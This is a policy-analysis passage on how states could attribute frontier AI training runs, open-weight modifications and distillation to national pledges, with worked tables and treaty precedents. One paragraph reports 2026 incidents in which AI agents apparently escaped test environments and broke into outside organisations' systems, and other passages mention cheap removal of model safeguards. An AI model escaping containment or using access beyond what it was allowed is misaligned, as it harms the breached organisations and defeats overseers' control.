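The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a model can qualify by where it is built or where it is used. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

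| Law | What brings a developer under it | A model that stays inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Disputed |
| China's interim measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model at least partly in New York | Covered if the developer builds or runs it there |

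### The argument from market access

The argument for the market rule is that a model's users bear its risks and receive its benefits, so their government should have a say. Users do bear the risks that come from use, such as bad medical advice. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that the same model can write children's stories or help decide who gets a loan, and recommends regulating uses and their impact instead of the model's technical properties. That supports looking at where people use AI, but it also gives reason to doubt that a government can learn much about the risks it faces from a list of models. Other risks have nothing to do with customers. Thieves who steal a model's weights can use them to attack a country where the developer has never sold anything.

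A second premise is that market states can withhold access. They can block a website, forbid payments to the developer and punish local businesses that use the model. These measures don't stop every VPN user, but they can cost the developer most of its income from the country. They are much less effective against open-weight models, because copies remain on people's computers after the developer has left.

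The argument also holds only if developers value the market enough to accept conditions. Suppose an outside safety test costs $50 million and a small state brings the developer $20 million a year in profit. The developer would rather leave than take the test for that state alone. If ten such states asked for the same test and accepted one result, they would together bring in $200 million a year, and the developer would probably take the test.

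Hacker and colleagues propose roughly this. They want states too weak to enforce their rules abroad to form coalitions and shape international technical standards. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes a similar view of countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, where foreign companies hold most of the power over AI. The EU is in a stronger position because it is already a coalition, with about 450 million residents. It also needs the leverage because, as the Council of the EU acknowledges, frontier capabilities are mainly developed elsewhere.

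If all three premises hold, a state with a large market can get a developer to test a model or disclose information about it. That doesn't mean the state can limit training. Testing takes some money and a few weeks, but complying with a training cap could mean giving up the whole model and its income from every other country. The developer would probably keep training and sell that state an older model.

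### Delayed and withheld releases in Europe

Developers have changed products to stay in the European market. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries that May but left out the EU until July. Between the two launches, the Irish regulator complained that Google had not given it enough information.

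In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to those models. But it exempted end users of products that contained them, so someone in the EU could still use an American company's app built on a model that EU companies were not allowed to download.

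These cases show real leverage over products and some over training data. In these cases, no developer made a training run smaller, and all three came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. The causes of a delay are also hard to establish, because a company short of chips may prefer to blame regulators.

Meta's decision also shows a weakness of counting models by where they are offered. When a developer withholds a model from the EU, the EU's count is lower, even though the developer has trained the same model.

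### Models that are never released

The most serious objection to the market rule is that a model used only by its developer has no market, so no state counts it. Such a model may be the most capable one, since developers use new models before they sell them. Some developers may never sell their best models, if using them for research is worth more than selling them or the risk of misuse is too high.

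Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm without having any customers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During tests, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident in which a Google model entered the systems of three companies.

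Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The investigation raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing.

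The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its guidelines also require developers to estimate a model's training computation before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. For a 145-day run like the one in the five-state example, the Commission would know about the model before a tenth of the computation was complete.

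However, Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that phrase includes a test that was supposed to stay in an isolated environment. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify developers' pre-release duties, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation of them.

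Each side has difficulty explaining part of the text. Requiring notification during training would make little sense if nothing before release counted, but the exclusion for development would have almost no effect if everything did. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to apply the early duties only to models that the developer intends to sell in the EU. That would give the Commission advance notice of most commercial models, but a developer could avoid the duties by saying it had no plans to release its model.

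The Act's coverage of internal use might close part of this gap. *Beyond Training* cites legal research by Pistillo, who finds that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with only narrow exceptions. Under the Commission's FAQ, the Act could also cover a model that writes the code for a chatbot on sale in Europe, if that work is essential to the service. A model that only helps design its own successor is a harder case. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

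A market state could avoid the argument by attaching conditions to the company instead of the model. It could require any developer that sells anything there to report all its training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including those for models it doesn't plan to release. The EU could apply this rule to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell products in Europe. The rule would not cover a developer with no products, or a government laboratory that built models only for the armed forces. The state would also have to rely on the developer's own reports of what it was training, unless the host state or the home state checked them.

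SB 53 avoids the problem by starting its duties when training starts. It also requires developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a pledge that did the same would still need a rule for assigning each training run to a state. A model has no users before release, so that rule would have to use the location of the chips or the nationality of the developer. Duties before release are therefore a good answer to the objection only if the pledge also includes another attribution rule.

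### Dividing a model among its markets

A model sold in 150 countries counts 150 times, because each country's entry only records that people there can get the model. The number of entries also depends on who signs the pledge. If the 150 countries include all 27 EU members and the EU signs as a single party, the model has 124 entries.

Governments that want national figures to add up could divide the run among countries by users, by revenue or by the computation used to answer each country's users. In the following invented example, E is a rich country with many paying subscribers, F is a populous country where most people use the free version, and G is a small country whose software companies run AI agents all day.

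| State | Share of users | Share of revenue | Share of serving computation | FLOP by users | FLOP by revenue | FLOP by serving computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 60% | 30% | 1×10^26 | 3×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 |
| F | 70% | 15% | 30% | 3.5×10^26 | 7.5×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |
| G | 10% | 25% | 40% | 5×10^25 | 1.25×10^26 | 2×10^26 |

Each method gives the largest share to a different state, so governments are unlikely to agree on one easily.

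User numbers are simple to understand, and developers already track them. But a person who asks one question a month counts as much as an engineer running ten agents, and the developer may not know how many people use apps that other companies build on its model.

Revenue appears in audited accounts and is a rough measure of how much customers value the model. However, the accounts would have to show where the customers were, not just where the company booked its sales. Revenue would also leave out free users, and an open-weight model might have no revenue to divide.

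Inference, the computation used to answer users' requests, is the measure closest to actual use, and the developer's logs can link each request to a country, except for VPN traffic. The computation has to be assigned to the user's country rather than the server's, or a country with many data centres would be credited with use that happened elsewhere. Developers treat these numbers as trade secrets, and *Beyond Training* found that none of the main computing thresholds places any duty on inference. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody has complete logs of its use.

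None of these shares exists while the model is in training, so they cannot help a government decide whether to allow the training run. They are more useful for dividing the cost of a shared testing agency, where a rough annual figure is good enough.

Listing the same model in several countries does not weaken a promise that no untested model will go on sale, because each market state only needs to know whether the model has passed its tests. Governments could give each model an identification number and list it in full in every country where it is offered. Anyone who wanted a world total could then count each number once.

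## Modified copies of open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them and offer the result under a new name. A modified copy has at least two developers, often in different countries, so a pledge has to specify how much of the model counts towards each.

### What happens after publication

The developer usually uploads the weights to a repository such as Hugging Face. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight the file is about a terabyte. It takes 14 minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second, after which the new owner needs nothing more from Moonshot.

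Many people fine-tune the model for a particular job. Others merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation but usually works only if both models come from the same original. People also compress the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four would halve the K2.5 file and let the model run on cheaper equipment, usually with some loss of quality. A hosting company can also run the model on its own servers and sell access. A customer may therefore be using a compressed model merged from two fine-tuned copies without knowing who trained the original.

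### How Cursor built Composer 2

The American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, in March 2026. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the engineers continued pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, it scored 73.7, only slightly above the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for K2.5.

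This modification took more computation than training the original model. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on X, in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, that about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, so Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 has the same base, and The Decoder reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computation, nearly six times the original. Cursor gave proportions, not FLOP totals, and it had a reason to emphasise its own contribution.

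Most modifications are far cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. When reports about the base model appeared, a co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's friendly response, quoted in Willison (2026), said that Cursor had used K2.5 through the American platform Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A government relying on the launch post would have taken Composer 2 for an entirely American model.

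The territorial rule would divide Cursor's part of the work again, because the production training job used AI chips in three regions. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts for reinforcement learning. After each update, these clusters downloaded only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes at a time.

### Other American products with Chinese models

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on this practice on 20 November 2026. They began their investigation in April and questioned companies including Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

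The rental platform Airbnb has said that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so payment records would not reveal this use.

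The chairmen oppose the practice. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they compare it with American networks' use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the networks bought cheaply and later had to remove at great expense. The chairmen's conclusions about dependence are debatable, but the facts about use come from the companies themselves. Three companies are too few for a national estimate, and the chairmen found that much of the use is hard to track. They write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

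*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That model would have no Chinese base to attribute.

### Four states that could count the copy

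The case for attributing a modified copy to the original developer's home state is that the copy inherits most of its general abilities from the base model, which the developer chose to publish. Extraction-based emissions accounting similarly assigns emissions to the country that extracted the fuel. But attributing copies this way would count all of Composer 2 towards China, although an American company did three quarters of the computation and the Chinese government has no authority over that company's engineers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it.

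Attributing a modified model to the modifier's home state works well for Cursor, because that state can question the people who made the changes and require them to test the result. The approach works badly if an engineer in a small country spends a few thousand dollars removing the safeguards from a model that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train. Counting the whole model there would make the country look like a frontier power, while counting only the engineer's own computation would record a dangerous change as close to zero.

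Attribution by hosting platform has a practical advantage, since a few platforms distribute most open-weight models and can delete files or demand information about their origin. However, Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States would have to count much of China's open-weight output as its own, including models from Zhipu, a developer on an American export blacklist. People can also share copies without a platform.

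A model's use can be counted towards the final user's state, because the user decides what the model does and the user's government is often best able to punish misuse. This works for Airbnb, an American company using American servers. But an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Until investigators identify such an attacker, nobody knows which state the use should count towards.

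A pledge based on nationality would work better if it kept the original training in the first developer's entry and added a separate entry for a modifier that makes a substantial change. If Moonshot used *B* FLOP for K2.5, China would record *B* and the United States about 3*B*. The model's total would be about 4*B*, which passes 10^25 FLOP if *B* is more than about 2.5×10^24. Host platforms and users' governments could still have duties, such as recording a model's origin, without counting the model as theirs.

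### The European Commission's one-third threshold

The EU has already had to decide when a change is substantial. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the company with the legal duties for it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses this test:

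computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

The Commission expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data and to change the model in ways that the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation.

Some developers don't publish how much computation they used for training. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk.

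A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the safety duties for such models. The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases, which spares small companies a lot of paperwork.

Composer 2 appears to be one of those cases, only eight months after the guidelines. Cursor's figure may include the computation for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, which the Commission might leave out for a model without systemic risk. But even if all of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning and only a fifth of the computation updated the weights, as in INTELLECT-2, that fifth would be 0.6 times the original model's training computation, well above one third.

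### What the threshold misses

Suppose a developer in state A publishes a model that took 3×10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is 10^25. The table shows four possible changes to the model. The figure for removing safeguards is based on an assumed budget of $4,000, which buys 2,000 chip-hours at the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour.

| Change | FLOP added | Share of the original | Above one third? |
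|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | Very little | Close to 0% | No |
| Removing the safeguards | 2.9×10^21 | 0.01% | No |
| Fine-tuning for legal work | 3×10^23 | 1% | No |
| Long further training on code | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | Yes |

Removing the safeguards takes about a hundredth as much computation as the legal fine-tuning, so any FLOP threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the law firm. A pledge would need a separate test for changes that remove safeguards, however little computation they use. The Commission has some room for such a test because the one-third test is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk is enough in principle. The separate test would be difficult to enforce, though, because the modifier may be an anonymous person with a rented server.

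A series of smaller changes can also stay below the threshold. If five companies in turn each add 8×10^24 FLOP, each adds at most 27% of the computation used to make the version it received. None of them becomes a provider, even though together they add 4×10^25 FLOP, more than the original developer used. Governments could prevent this by requiring each modifier to publish the model's origin and the total computation added so far. The company that pushed the total past the threshold would then have a provider's duties, although it might object that other companies had made most of the changes.

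The fraction also becomes too generous for very large models. For an open-weight model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, one third is about 1.7×10^26, so a company could add 1.5×10^26 without crossing the threshold. A pledge covering runs of 10^26 FLOP would include the same amount of training if it were done from scratch. If the company didn't know and couldn't estimate the original computation, its threshold would be only 3.3×10^24, a fiftieth as high. A fixed limit on added computation, used alongside the fraction, would remove this anomaly.

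Merging models can also lead to double counting. The Commission includes the training computation of the original weights in a merged model's total. If two copies share a base trained with 8×10^24 FLOP and each was fine-tuned with another 10^24 FLOP, the merged model reflects 10^25 FLOP of distinct training. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.8×10^25 FLOP because it counts the base twice.

### Distillation

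Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The two can have completely different designs. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so it can distil a closed model as well as an open one.

Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train Kimi K3.

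Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's outputs.

Xian's dates are a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pre-training, which normally takes weeks or months, but they don't rule out a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers just before release. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. The House chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs, but that general finding doesn't establish that K3 was trained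 on them.

Even if the accusation is true, K3 should count towards China under the nationality rule, because Moonshot chose the design and ran the training that produced the weights. Attributing K3 to the home state of the teacher model's developer would add it to the American total, although Anthropic had no say in K3's development and American officials objected to it.

The Commission's method supports the same conclusion. It excludes the computation that trained the teacher but includes the computation that generated private training data for the student, even for answers that the developer discarded. The included amount can be tiny. If a teacher uses 100 billion weights for each token and generates 10 billion tokens, at about two FLOP per weight, the answers take 2×10^21 FLOP. This is 0.002% of a 10^26 run, so distillation would barely appear in the accounts even if it had greatly improved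 the student. Checking who buys large volumes of answers would address distillation more directly than an attribution rule.

### What the state of release can still do

The state of release is the home state of the developer that publishes the weights. A recall order from the European Commission works if the developer runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, the order can end official downloads and stop law-abiding companies from selling access, but it can't delete private copies.

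The state still has power over the developer and the developer's knowledge of the model. It could require the developer to disclose how much computation it used to train the model, which modifiers need to know for the one-third test, and to report dangers discovered after release. It could also warn other governments and the main hosting companies, and forbid the developer to publish a stronger version until it has fixed the problem. Due diligence depends on what a state can do, so losing control of the copies would reduce the state's duty but not end it.

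Prevention has to happen before a model's weights are published, so a pledge could require outside testing of every open-weight model above a set size. The tests would be run with the safeguards removed and after some hostile fine-tuning, because other people will be able to do both. The EU already withholds its open-source exemptions from models with systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce those risks even if they release the weights for free.

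Zhipu's newest model illustrates the need for such a test. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A test before release might have revealed this while Zhipu could still keep the weights private. But the Chinese government, which would be responsible for the test, might not have stopped the release, because it would also have a reason to want publication. The House chairmen note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

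Testers at release also can't predict what a well-funded modifier will do later. With a modest budget, they could discover how easily K2.5's safeguards can be removed, but not what Cursor would achieve with three times the original computation. Such a large modification needs a big cluster and usually an identifiable company, so the modifier's home state can require a new test before that company releases its version. Cheap changes by anonymous people are much harder to supervise afterwards, so the release test is the better safeguard against them. If the state of release has made no pledge, other governments can impose conditions on companies that host or modify the model, but they can't require a test before the weights become public.

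## Gaps and double counting when states use different rules

When two states use different attribution rules, some training runs can count towards neither state and others towards both, even if each government applies its own rule correctly. National pledges are likely to have this problem because governments write them separately and already classify AI in different ways. For example, China's official computing statistics go by territory, while American controls on AI chip exports often go by the customer's headquarters. If China based its pledge on territory and the United States based its pledge on headquarters, a Chinese company's training run in an American data centre would count towards neither country.

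### Two states with different rules

Suppose all of one year's frontier training involves two states, A and B (not the A and B of the five-state example). One unit is 10^26 FLOP. A's companies do 6 units of training at home and 3 in B. B's companies do 2 units at home and 1 in A. The true total is 12 units.

| Rules | A reports | B reports | Sum | Units missed | Units counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
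| Both use territory | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Both use nationality | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A uses territory, B nationality | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| A uses nationality, B territory | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 3 |

When both states use the same rule, every unit counts once, although A's total is 7 under one rule and 9 under the other.

When A uses territory and B uses nationality, neither state counts the 3 units that A's companies train in B. A leaves them out because the training happens abroad, and B leaves them out because the companies are foreign. Both states count the 1 unit that B's companies train in A. The sum is therefore 12 − 3 + 1 = 10. Someone who knew the true total might conclude from the shortfall that only 2 units are missing, when 3 are missing and 1 is counted twice.

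If the states make the opposite choices, both count the 3 units that A's companies train in B, and neither counts the 1 unit that B's companies train in A. Their counts add up to 12 − 1 + 3 = 14.

The reported total can be correct even when some units are missing and others are counted twice. If B's companies trained 3 units in A instead of 1, the true total would be 14. With A using territory and B using nationality, the states would report 9 and 5, which also add up to 14 because the 3 units counted twice would offset the 3 that neither state reported.

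Companies can also widen the gap. When A uses territory and B uses nationality, neither state counts what A's companies train in B, so one of A's companies that wants to avoid both pledges will train there. If A's companies moved all their training to B, A would report 1 unit and B would report 3. The reported sum would fall from 10 to 4 while the true total stayed at 12.

### Adding a state that has made no pledge

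A third state, N, has made no pledge and reports nothing. A's companies train 2 more units in N, and N's companies train 1 unit in B, so the true total is now 15.

| Rules | A reports | B reports | Sum | Units missed | Units counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use territory | 7 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Both use nationality | 11 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| A uses territory, B nationality | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
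| A uses nationality, B territory | 11 | 6 | 17 | 1 | 3 |

Even if A and B use the same rule, it no longer covers all training. The territorial rule misses training by A's companies in N, and the nationality rule misses training by N's companies in B. The result is worst when A uses territory and B uses nationality, because their reports still add up to 10 units, as before, although 3 more units have been trained worldwide.

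If N's companies also trained at home, neither A nor B would count that training under a territory or nationality rule. They could influence it only indirectly, through the chips they sell to N or the models they allow on their own markets.

### When double counting does harm

Double counting causes harm when someone has to add up the national figures. Suppose the two states from the earlier example have agreed to train no more than 12 units a year between them, and they train exactly 12. If A uses nationality and B uses territory, their reports add up to 14, and they will have to cut 2 units even though they are within the limit. If they make the opposite choices, their reports add up to 10, and regulators could approve 2 more units and unknowingly break the limit.

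Double counting also lets two governments claim credit for one reduction. Suppose one of B's companies cancels its 1-unit run in A. Because A counts by territory and B by nationality, both totals fall by 1, so the governments can announce a combined cut of 2 units when the actual cut is 1. If the pledge rewarded reductions, for instance by letting states sell unused allowance, A and B could each sell the same unit.

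### When double counting is useful

A promise that no large run will start without a safety test still works if two states count the same run, as it does when a run is split among several hosts. The overlap may even help catch untested runs. If the host state and the home state each miss one untested run in five, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 25.

The two governments' failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because both may rely on the same figures from the developer and each may assume that the other is checking. Overlapping oversight is most useful when the governments use different evidence, with the host state reading the operator's bills and the home state questioning the executives. It also burdens the developer, which may face two tests or conflicting orders, though the states can reduce this burden by accepting each other's results.

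The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) provides a precedent for duties of this kind. It covers activities, such as running a chemical plant, that could damage a neighbouring country. When several states have jurisdiction over the same activity, each must comply with the duty to prevent harm, and they must do so jointly where appropriate. The articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences, so they may well not apply to training a model, but states could adopt the same principle in a pledge.

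A training run that no state counts is missing from the total, and no government has a duty to check it. Gaps are also harder to correct than double counting, because an official can delete a duplicate entry, but a missed run leaves no entry to find. Governments that cannot agree on which of them is responsible for a safety test should therefore let their duties overlap. To calculate a total, they still need a way to assign each run to one state.

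### How three treaty texts combine the rules

Treaties on dangerous technology often list several links between a state and an activity, any one of which is enough. The oldest of the three examples here is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (official text from UNODA), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Article III requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of nuclear material in all peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere".

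The International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities use "jurisdiction" for activities that international law authorises a state to govern, which can include its companies' work abroad. They reserve "control" for places where a state has power in practice without a legal right to it, such as occupied land. If the words have the same meanings in the treaty, a company's control over a foreign data centre does not amount to control by its home government.

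Article III makes inspections compulsory only for states that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI treaty that likewise exempted the leading powers would leave out most frontier training. Article III also forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons, including one that never joined the treaty, unless the material comes under inspection. An AI treaty could similarly allow chip sales to N only if N declared the runs on those chips.

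Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes and analyses a more detailed clause, Article VII of the convention. Each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids to states. It must "not permit" such activity in any place under its control, which Sims takes to mean that it must act against the activity. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world.

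The nationality part applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. An engineer from A who made chemical weapons abroad would come under A's law, but a company registered in A would not. The same limit would seriously weaken an AI pledge, because companies do the frontier training.

Good wording also needs national laws to implement it. Sims reports that by early 2003, more than five years after the convention took effect, only 42 of its 150 parties had laws covering all the key areas. The other 108 had no such laws, laws with gaps, or laws the secretariat did not know about. If three randomly chosen parties had shared a duty at that time, the chance that none was among the 42 would have been about 37%.

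The third text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far below today's frontier. Each party would promise not to conduct such runs or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each party would also have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP before they start.

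The draft defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". One government could read it as covering companies operating on its territory, and another as covering its own companies wherever they operate. If A adopted the first reading and B the second, they would recreate the 3-unit gap under a single treaty.

The draft's article on research is clearer. It forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing controlled chips. Scher and colleagues explain that this covers a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article does not apply to training itself, but similar wording would work for training runs.

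### What the clauses cover in the five-state example

In the five-state example, a parent company in A owns a subsidiary in B. The subsidiary trains a model in C for users in E, on chips that a company from D owns and operates. The table applies each clause's wording to this training run, as if the clause covered AI training and bound every state.

| State | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | "Any entity within its jurisdiction" |
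|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered if jurisdiction extends to the parent's projects abroad | People directing the run from A, and A's nationals anywhere | The parent, but perhaps not its foreign subsidiary |
| B | Covered if jurisdiction extends to B's companies abroad | Staff working in B, and B's nationals anywhere | The subsidiary |
| C | Covered, by territory | Covered, because the data centre is on its territory | The developer, if training in C brings it within C's jurisdiction |
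| D | Covered if jurisdiction extends to D's companies abroad | Only D's nationals | The operator, though it might say that it only rents out machines |
| E | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

C has the clearest duty under the two existing treaties. D's duty is less clear, but a ban on assisting would cover D because its company hosts the run and provides the chips. None of the clauses gives E a duty merely because its residents use the finished model. A pledge meant to enlist E's help would need a separate clause, such as one making a safety test a condition of sale.

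Broad clauses prevent gaps between the parties but allow double counting. If A and B in the two-state example each counted every run on its territory or by its companies, A would report 10 units and B would report 6. Together they would cover all 12 units but count 4 of them twice. This is a sensible way to assign duties, and the governments could then correct the total with one of several remedies.

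### One common rule

If all parties adopt the same rule, gaps and double counting between them disappear. Getting them to agree on a rule is difficult because each rule gives some states a larger total than others.

States also have to define the common rule in the same way, or gaps and double counting can remain. Suppose A and B both choose nationality, but A goes by place of registration and B by the ultimate parent's headquarters. A developer registered in B with a parent headquartered in A would count towards neither state, and one registered in A with a parent headquartered in B would count towards both.

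Even a fully agreed rule would still miss some of the runs that involve N.

### Overlapping duties with a lead state

A pledge could place a duty on every state linked to a training run but make one of them the lead state. The lead state would count the run in its total, arrange the safety test and tell the others the result. The other states could still step in if the lead state did nothing.

The home state could take the lead if it has made the pledge, and the host state could do so otherwise. In the example with N, A would then lead on 11 units, including the 2 that its companies train in N. B would lead on 4, including the 1 that N's companies train in B. Together they would report each of the 15 units exactly once. If the order were reversed, the total would still be 15, with 9 for A and 6 for B.

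The International Law Commission puts territory first when jurisdictions compete, except where a state has to yield jurisdiction on its own territory. For example, when a foreign ship is merely passing through a state's waters, the flag state has the duty. By the same reasoning, if Saudi Arabia gave up its powers over a foreign government's data hub, that government should lead on the runs there. For safety tests in general, the home state seems the better choice, because it can question the people who know the model.

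Nuclear inspectors use a similar system for material that moves between countries. Under the model agreement between governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprinted in IAEA (2026), the exporting state is responsible for the material until the importing state takes over, no later than when the material arrives. The two governments agree on the handover point in advance. A state does not become responsible just because a shipment crosses its territory or travels under its flag.

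If the state hosting the training were the lead state, a developer that pre-trained a model in one state and continued training it in another would need a similar handover. But unlike exported uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so the developer can keep the original in the first state. That state should therefore keep its duty to protect the weights after the second takes over as lead.

### A shared register of runs

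The governments could instead keep a joint list of training runs. Each run would have one numbered entry giving the developer, its parent company, and the FLOP used at each site. Governments could still use different rules for their national totals, because anyone could calculate the world total by adding up the runs.

In the two-state example, the register would contain all 12 units, so officials could see that neither state had claimed the 3 that A's companies trained in B, which a list of national totals would not show.

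Both the developer and the data-centre operator should report the compute used. If the developer declared 4×10^26 FLOP and the operator's bills implied 5×10^26, someone would have to explain the difference. The IAEA model agreement uses a similar check. Governments account for what their facilities send and receive, and the accounts list differences between the shipper's measurement and the receiver's on a separate line. The agreement also makes it harder to avoid notification by splitting a shipment, since small shipments to the same state within three months count together.

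Operators' reports don't help if nobody declares the run, so a chip register would also be useful. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, and to update the list at least every 90 days. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can do about 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the developers using them had registered runs totalling only 10^26 FLOP in that time, inspectors could ask what the other 2.1×10^26 FLOP were used for.

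Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation when they compare the recorded amount of material with the amount present. The calculation works better for uranium, which is still there if nobody uses it. Unused chip time leaves nothing behind, so an operator could say that the chips had been idle or answering users' questions, and inspectors would need power or billing records to check.

### Adjustments like those for emission credits

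Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. Both countries might then claim the same cut. To avoid this double counting, they make "corresponding adjustments", as Climate Focus' *Corresponding Adjustments* describes.

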